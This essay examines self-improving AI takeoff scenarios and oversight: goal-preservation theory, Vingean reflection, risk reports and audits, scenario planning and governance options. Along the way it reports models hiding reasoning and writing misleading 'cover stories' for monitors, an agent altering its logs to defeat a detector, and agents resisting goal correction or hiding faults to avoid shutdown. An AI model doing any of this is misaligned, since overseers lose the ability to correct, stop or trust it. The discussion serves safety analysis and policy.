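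The theorem about realistic agents supports Omohundro. If such an agent starts with the best possible policy for its goal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that serve that goal equally well. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already given a similar proof for agents that edit themselves only when the edit brings a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and showed that the agent still won't make a harmful edit by rating it equal to no edit.

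The proof assumes an agent that plans perfectly and knows exactly what each edit would do. It also assumes that edits affect the agent's surroundings and scores only through what the agent then does. No trained network meets these conditions, so the theorem describes a limit that very capable systems might approach. The theorem does not rule out tampering with the measurements the scores depend on.

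"Safe" here also means safe as judged by the agent's original goal. A realistic agent keeps that goal from drifting, so it would also resist its designers' attempts to correct the goal if they had got it wrong. If they intended the goal to change as the agent learned more, the agent would have a reason to turn that learning off.

A system that tries to preserve its goals still has to check whether a smarter successor shares them. This problem is called Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines it as reasoning about a thinking system, especially one very similar to yourself, when you cannot predict its exact outputs. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict the chess computer's exact moves, or they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

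*The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of a talk by Omohundro, shows why stating the goals can also be hard. If people want a chess program to play checkers as well, it has to weigh one game against the other. A successor might inherit both goals but weigh them differently.

Arbital describes one approach, in which an agent reasons about all of its successor's actions at once instead of predicting each one. For example, the agent might try to prove that its successor will take only actions that the successor has proved to be good. But the agent then has to trust the successor's proofs. Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot fully prove that those proofs are reliable, even if the successor uses the same axioms. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate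 Soares on how an agent might reason reliably about its later versions despite such problems.

This difficulty could slow a takeoff, because a system trying to preserve its goals might not build a successor it cannot verify. A less careful system would rely on tests, as people do, and its goals might drift over many versions. People trying to check a system much smarter than themselves have the same problem.

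### Reach

1. Sensors around the world give a system detailed knowledge of what is happening.
2. Connected devices give it ways to act.
3. Therefore, a system with access to both could act in more places than people could defend.

Reading a sensor is different from controlling a machine. A river gauge only measures, and permission to download its readings gives no control over the dam upstream. Instruments and machines also have many owners, and a system would need access from each of them.

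These barriers have gaps. Some devices, such as pump controllers, both report readings and accept commands. A forecasting system with no access to any machine still affects the world whenever a dam operator follows its forecast. A system also does not always need the owner's permission to gain access to a machine. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) attributes this year's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models.

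Having many owners also protects some things better than others. Suppose 20 owners each run their own machines, and a system has a 10% chance of getting into any one owner's network. If the chances are independent, it will almost certainly fail to get into all 20. But the chance that it gets into at least one is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If the owners use the same software, a single flaw could let the system into many networks at once. How much this matters depends on what the machines control, since access to twenty dams would be more dangerous than access to twenty garden sprinklers.

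### Dependence

1. As a system becomes more useful, more services rely on it.
2. Switching it off then harms everyone who uses those services.
3. Therefore, people may leave it running even when they can stop it and have good reason to.

Suppose engineers suspect a fault that would cause $100 million of damage. If shutting the system down to investigate costs $1 million, a shutdown is worthwhile when the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1%. If more services come to rely on the system and a shutdown costs $20 million, the chance has to exceed 20%. The off-switch works as well as before, but people will use it later because they will wait for stronger evidence of a fault, which may be a sensible choice.

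The best response is to keep a fallback. A city can keep crews who know how to run its pumps by hand, and engineers can return to an earlier version of the software instead of shutting everything down. Waymo was able to stop its driverless freeway rides nationwide because its cars could still use city streets and passengers had other ways to travel.

But fallbacks need upkeep, and people have little reason to pay for that upkeep when the main system rarely fails. The crews who can run them retire, and other software comes to depend on data that only the newest version supplies. Some of this dependence already exists in programming, where METR has found many developers unwilling to work without AI. Dependence can develop without a fast takeoff or a system with its own goals, so this argument requires the fewest assumptions of the four.

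### The case against a rapid loss of control

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2019 report that advanced AI need not be a single agent that rewrites itself. It could instead consist of many separate services, each with a limited task, and some of those tasks could be parts of AI research. One service might write training code, another test it, and a third look for faults in the results. Progress could then become recursive without any system modifying itself.

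This is a good answer to the argument about goals, because a service that finishes one task and stops gains little from protecting its goals for the future. Drexler reviewed the report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, after language models had become widespread. He stressed that the rewards in reinforcement learning adjust a model's weights and are not necessarily something the trained model seeks. He also argued that people can prevent separate services from colluding by giving them different knowledge and roles, having them compete, and not letting them remember earlier exchanges.

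Language models have weakened the case in other ways, as Drexler acknowledged. One model can do many jobs, so building a general agent looks easier than he had expected. He thought people would probably build such agents even though services made them less valuable. A model trained on human writing can also imitate a power-seeking agent, whether or not doing so serves any goal. Services may also be less separate in practice. When Anthropic tested its models' research judgement, for instance, another copy of Claude scored the answers.

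A group of services could still change faster than people can review it. Drexler replied that people can monitor safety and give guidance from outside the core research loop, so oversight need not slow basic research. He accepted that automating the development of applications that act in the world raises different risks. A flood-control service would be one such application.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because better methods take time to become useful products, and people and organisations take time to adopt them. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until their owners redesigned them around it.

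Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with driverless cars, whose feedback loop took more than two decades because each stage of road testing had to be safe.

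*AI as Normal Technology* concludes that people can keep control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. A summary of the paper lists tools for this, including audits, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and "least privilege", or giving a program only the access its task requires. Least privilege would directly limit what a sensor system could do, because a forecasting system needs to read gauges but not to operate pumps.

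*AI is not normal technology*, the essay's most direct reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a technology isn't continuous with earlier ones just because its effects are gradual. It also argues that it is deeply wrong to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. The first point seems right. A technology can spread slowly and still be hard to control once it has spread, and slow adoption gives people time to become dependent on it.

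A second problem is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. If Mills is right about the Hugging Face hack, models can also cause serious harm before their public release. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant. The case for slow change is therefore much stronger for sensors, pumps and power grids than for the software-only loop.

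### What present systems show

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report that assessed the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did go unnoticed, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, including that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

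METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

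The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither. The reason for the low rating matters more here than the rating. If a system is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm, it becomes less safe as its abilities grow, unless the safeguards also improve.

More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates over newer models inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop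 training new models.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe. The company also said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed part of one model's training to improve security. In the responses Mills reports, neither company disputed what the employees said about the tests.

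The article relies on unnamed employees and does not say what share of their colleagues agree, so outsiders cannot check how common or well founded the concern is. It does not contradict METR's review, which covered models from July, because the employees were talking about stronger models. Both accounts concern models that people train one version at a time, and neither directly addresses a system that rewrites itself from sensor readings.

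Better evidence is hard to get. Cotra writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

### Safeguards for a system that changes itself

A continuous audit would let outsiders examine each change as it happens instead of reading a report months later. Anthropic began something close to this in October. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. But it redacted parts of METR's November assessment, so the public still had to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

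Auditors can also miss things in plain sight. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses that one of the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed.

A log of changes, like the flight recorder that Glenn proposed, would help people trace a fault to the edit that caused it. The log should be on a separate computer where the system can add entries but not alter them, since an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment defeated a detector by changing what its logs recorded. Engineers can also add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous one, so that if someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. The codes cannot show whether an entry was accurate when the system wrote it. Even an accurate log may be impossible to interpret, because after one night of retraining, the log for a model the size of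 GPT-3 could list 175 billion changed numbers.

Engineers can require evidence before a change takes effect. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests that every self-modification should carry a proof that the system keeps certain properties. This is more practical than the Gödel machine's requirement, because the proof only has to show that an edit is harmless in specified ways, not that it is useful. A proof might show that new code never writes to the log, but it could not show that the system will treat people well unless someone first defined good treatment mathematically.

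Staged adoption limits the damage from faults that get past these checks. A new flood forecaster might run on ten rivers for a month, then on a hundred, and only then everywhere. This works well for common faults that show up quickly, but a small trial will probably miss a rare one. A system that could recognise the trial might also behave well until it ended. Staging also makes every cycle longer, which brings back the pressure from competitors.

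The last resort is an off-switch that the system cannot alter, such as a relay that cuts the power and has no connection to the network. It cannot stop copies running on other people's computers, and a network like Vinge's Digital Gaia has no single place to install one. Someone also has to decide to use the switch, and a realistic agent of the kind that Everitt and colleagues describe could have a reason to prevent that decision, for example by hiding a fault. Operators can test the switch with regular planned shutdowns, which would also give the pump crews practice, but each shutdown interrupts the services that rely on the system.

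## How scenarios can inform decisions now

Review teams, fallbacks and off-switches take time to set up, so people have to decide on them before anyone knows how large r is or how much progress depends on slow physical feedback. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, while a scenario describes one possible future in detail so that people can test a decision against it. For example, a river forecast might give a 10% chance that the water passes five metres tomorrow. In a scenario, planners would assume the water is at five metres, at night, with the power out at the pumping station, and ask whether the crew could still run the pumps. Whether the true chance is 10% or 1%, this exercise could reveal that the station has no generator.

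Replying to commentators in the late 1990s, Vinge wrote that he did not know what the future held, but that plausible scenarios could suggest symptoms to watch for and the safest strategies. In one of his scenarios, human-level AI never arrives because large software systems become unmanageable, however good the hardware gets. He thought big software failures would be a poor sign of this future, since some would also happen on the way to the Singularity. A better sign would be engineers keeping to predictable, deterministic methods for their most powerful systems, in which case he would bet on this future. He thought the Singularity was more likely if they turned to unpredictable methods resembling biology. He expected to know in ten or fifteen years, and neural networks began to take over AI research in 2012, around the time he expected.

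### From a decision to a set of signposts

The method starts with a decision, such as whether a government should make companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI. Planners then look for the uncertainties that matter most to that decision and that the decision-maker cannot control. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used a technique called morphological analysis, which involves listing the main unknowns, giving each a few possible values and discarding combinations that contradict themselves. Six unknowns with three values each make 729 combinations before any are discarded. The study built its five final scenarios on two variables, one of which is whether automated AI research makes capabilities grow rapidly.

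Each scenario needs a believable path from the present, and the scenarios have to differ in ways that could change the decision. Planners then test every option in every scenario and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. Sometimes a conclusion also holds in every scenario. The think tank's press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, reports that society changes significantly in all five scenarios, whatever AI turns out to be capable of. The reliability of such a conclusion depends on the range of scenarios, because omitting an awkward possibility can make a fragile policy look safe.

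The last step is to choose signposts, which are observable events that show which scenario is coming about. A formula makes Vinge's point about software failures precise:

new odds of a future = old odds × (chance of the signpost in that future / chance of it in the others)

Suppose planners give a runaway takeoff a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that three doublings of efficiency in a row, each taking less time than the last, have a 60% chance of happening in the runaway future and a 15% chance in the others. Seeing them would multiply the odds by 4, raising the probability of a runaway takeoff from 25% to 57%. Seeing a spectacular software failure that has a 90% chance of happening in every future would leave the probability at 25%.

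### Five ways to govern AGI

The Millennium Project, Glenn's think tank, has run one of the largest scenario studies on AI. It gathered answers to 22 questions from 55 AI leaders in the United States, China, Europe, Canada and Russia, interviewing some and using the published views of others. It released the answers in August 2023, so they are older than most of the evidence on self-improving agents. Next, 335 people from 65 countries assessed about 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance in a Real-Time Delphi. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes this as a survey that stays open for weeks so that people can read each other's arguments and revise their answers.

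Five authors, including Glenn and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, then wrote scenarios that run to 2035. They appeared in August 2026 in the Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026). Di Berardo (2026), in *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference*, sums up each one by how the world governs AI:

| Scenario | How the world governs AI |
|---|---|
| Humanity Gets Lucky | Countries cooperate in advance |
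| ASI Awakens | Governance is decentralised |
| Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister | Institutions evolve and incorporate rights |
| UN AGI Governance | The United Nations leads a structure with several levels |
| Too Little, Too Late | Institutions fail |

David Wood, another of the five authors, had already used the last title for a short story. In *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope* (Wood, 2024), people ignore a real cyberattack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, and then a flood of AI-made fakes in the 2024 elections. In 2027 terrorists use an AI model to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people. Governments finally start to act, but bad advice delays them by six months, and an even deadlier virus follows. The story shows well how many chances to act there might be, but it is less useful for recognising one, because Wood knew which events would turn out to be warnings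 and real governments would not.

The five scenarios are also more useful for some decisions than others. The UN General Assembly can choose whether to pursue UN-led governance, so for the Assembly this is partly an option rather than an uncertainty. A company or a small country has little say in this, so it could test its plans against all five scenarios. The project's recommendations are aimed at the UN. Ibon Zugasti, the project's deputy director, used the study in October to argue for a UN convention on AGI, a global system of safety certification and a UN agency.

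### Three futures for AI research

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute, sets out three futures that differ in how much of AI research AI takes over. In one, progress stalls, perhaps because larger models and more data don't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Favaro and Clark expect major changes even then. In the first weeks of one security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and fixing them became the bottleneck.

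In a future of compounding gains, AI does most of the research while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. In a future of full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace of progress depends largely on the supply of computing power. Small faults in today's models might grow from one generation to the next until people lost control, or the models might find alignment solutions that people had missed.

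Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks compounding gains will probably come next. A company that sells AI has an incentive to believe AI will keep improving, so this forecast needs outside support. METR later provided some, estimating that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

Favaro and Clark also accept that physical feedback would limit even the fastest future, since even a very intelligent AI would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. But their three futures vary only in the degree of automation, and they don't include a separate case in which AI does all the research but still has to wait for physical feedback.

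Their main recommendation is to create the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. A pause by one company would mostly change who is in the lead. A useful pause would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would also have to check that the others had stopped, which is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. It wouldn't have to act on this until someone builds a way to verify a pause, which the institute says it will work on.

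### One story in detail

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote one detailed story with a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. They drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. They wrote one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They aimed for predictive accuracy, so *AI 2027* is closer to a forecast than most scenarios, and it is fair to check it against events.

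The central mechanism of *AI 2027* has held up well so far. In the scenario, AI assistants speed up the leading company's algorithmic progress by 50% by early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic described AI's real contribution as well short of a doubling, and METR's estimates for October imply a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The scenario's main milestones are still to come. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum lists them as a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, all within months of one another in 2027. Models now match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks, but they are still worse at choosing what to work on, and the scenario's takeoff depends on their overcoming that weakness.

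The title of "AI 2027" has caused confusion. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. A forecast can have a median later than its most likely year. For example, the chance of AGI might be 5% before 2027, 25% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but the cumulative chance would not pass 50% until 2029. If 2027 ends without AGI, that will count against their forecast without refuting it.

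The same group has since written a scenario with the opposite purpose, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which they present as a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's outline, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately accept a situation in which each could destroy the others' computing power. Four months after publishing the scenario, the group sharply shortened its forecasts. Such a plan can remain useful after a forecast changes only if there is still time for its early steps.

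### Testing three rules in four futures

Suppose a government has to decide what to do about systems that rewrite themselves, but does not know whether r is above 1 or whether progress needs slow physical feedback. Together, these uncertainties give four possible futures. For example, let r be either 1.5 or 0.7, let the first doubling of efficiency take 12 months, and let slow feedback mean that no doubling can take less than a year.

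| Future | r | Slow feedback needed? | Efficiency after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | 1.5 | No | about 190 times the start |
| Seasonal | 1.5 | Yes | 16 times |
| Fading | 0.7 | No | about 8 times |
| Fading and seasonal | 0.7 | Yes | about 8 times |

Growth is equally fast in the two fading scenarios, because every doubling takes at least a year when r is 0.7. But the scenarios differ in how much a review would delay progress. If a system has to wait for the spring floods to test a change, reviewers can do much of their work in the meantime.

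The government has three options. It can wait, require companies to report on AI-led research, or require a review before a system adopts changes it made to itself. The costs below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and come from no study:

- If the government waits, the damage is 100 in Runaway, 40 in Seasonal and 4 in each fading future.
- Reports cost 4. They prevent three-quarters of the damage where officials have time to act on them, but only a quarter in Runaway.
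- Review prevents three-quarters of the damage everywhere. Its delays cost 24 where the loop could otherwise run quickly, and 10 where it has to wait for the physical world.

In Runaway, the total cost is therefore 24 + 25 = 49 for review, 4 + 75 = 79 for reports and 100 for waiting. An option's regret is its total cost minus that of the best option in the same future, so the regret here is 0 for review, 30 for reports and 51 for waiting.

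| Future (illustrative regret) | Wait | Reports | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | 51 | 30 | 0 |
| Seasonal | 26 | 0 | 6 |
| Fading | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Fading and seasonal | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Worst case | 51 | 30 | 21 |

A government that wants to minimize its worst regret would choose review, but this result is fragile. If the cost of delay in the two futures without slow feedback were 30 instead of 24, the worst regret would be 27 for review and 24 for reports, so the government would choose reports. The choice also depends on the decision rule. With the original numbers, if all four futures are equally likely, reports have a slightly lower average cost than review, 25.75 compared with 26.25.

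The case for reports over waiting is much more robust. Reports cost 1 unit more than waiting in the fading futures and save at least 21 units in the other two, so they are worth having if the chance that r exceeds 1 is more than about 5%. The published estimates of r make it hard to argue for a lower chance. Stronger objections would be that reports would cost far more than 4 units, or that officials would ignore them.

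A fourth option is to require reports now and start review automatically when a signpost appears, but review could then start too late. In Runaway, the third doubling ends in month 29, with software 8 times as efficient as at the start. If that were the signpost and the government then needed a year to recruit reviewers, the software would be about 40 times as efficient by the time they started work. The government would therefore need to have reviewers ready beforehand, which adds to the cost in the futures that never need them.

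### Why a good story can mislead

Adding detail to a story can make it feel more likely, even though every added event makes the whole story less likely. If a takeoff story has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance of the full story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Experts make this mistake too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test of professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. These estimates can't both be right, because the first includes every case of the second.

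People who write several scenarios can still overestimate how likely they are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that when experts worked through several possible futures in detail, they raised their probability estimates for so many of them that the total exceeded 100%.

However, in field experiments by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), experts changed their view of an investment depending on how it fared in a scenario. After using several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments. Flexibility is often sensible under uncertainty, but the experiments measured only the experts' judgements, not how the investments turned out. Good evidence on outcomes would require following many similar decisions for years, some made with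 scenarios and some without.

Organisations that run scenario exercises usually report what the exercises produced. The Millennium Project's *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* describes an earlier study of work and technology whose three scenarios led to 29 national workshops and a list of 90 actions, which an international panel then assessed. This shows that scenarios can get people to discuss policy, but not that the resulting policies were better. The project is collecting answers for a new study until 31 December (Di Berardo, 2026, *Deadline extended*). Its scenarios will also go to national workshops, which could record which policies participants favoured before and after reading them.

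People who use scenarios reply that they never meant them as predictions. In praise of *AI 2027* quoted by AI News, Yoshua Bengio wrote that nobody has a crystal ball but that such work can "help notice important questions". *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a Canadian workshop, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including superintelligence within five years. The reply that scenarios are not predictions is a good one when planners compare several futures, but weaker for a single story that aims to be accurate.

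A decision may also depend on only part of a scenario. If reports on AI-led research become useful once the first two of the five steps happen, the relevant chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and doubts about the later steps matter much less. Planners can check this by leaving out the later steps and asking whether they would still choose the same option.

### Decisions that are open now

In May 2025 a panel of experts chaired by Glenn sent proposals on AGI to the president of the UN General Assembly. Its members, listed in the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), included Bengio, the British AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. They asked for a special session of the Assembly to discuss four ideas, which the Millennium Project (2025) sets out:

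- a global observatory to track AGI research and warn governments early
- an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a framework convention, with shared objectives and flexible protocols
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible

Glenn argues for them in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), where he writes that humanity will inevitably lose control without regulation. The case for the observatory doesn't depend on so strong a claim because, like the reports in the worked example, it can be worthwhile even if a runaway takeoff is unlikely. It could also watch for signposts that no single country can see. Certification is closer to review, and it would have to cope with systems that change after people have approved them.

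A framework convention lets countries agree on principles first and add binding rules as they learn more. This suits an uncertain problem, but it takes time even when it goes well. Countries signed the framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and agreed on the protocol limiting ozone-depleting chemicals in September 1987, 30 months later. In Runaway, software would become more than eight times as efficient in that time. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) reports that Glenn wants countries to run foresight exercises that look 1, 5 and 10 years ahead. The one-year exercise matters most for the fastest futures, and countries would have to repeat it often.

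AI companies have set their own signposts, and Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) sets the critical level for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained fivefold speed-up, in which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024. In Runaway, the pace doubles in month 29 and reaches five times the original in month 47. The formula breaks down in month 58, so a company that waited for the fivefold speed-up would have less than a year left, and even less if it first waited several months to confirm that the speed-up would last.

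An early threshold is harder to measure, and METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up extends from below a doubling to above it. A company could decide beforehand whether to act when the central estimate crosses the threshold or when the top of the range does. Using the top of the range would give more warning but also more false alarms. Without such a rule, the company has to interpret the evidence when it has the most to lose by slowing down.

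The nearest deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (from the law firm Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

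The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Whoever writes the standards could ask auditors to record how long each new generation of models takes to develop, how quickly efficiency grows for a given amount of research effort, and how many of the changes AI systems make to themselves get human review before adoption. The first two measures would help distinguish Runaway from the other three futures, and the third would show how much difference a rule requiring review would make. Governments could use these figures as signposts only if the companies let the auditors share them, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest they might not.
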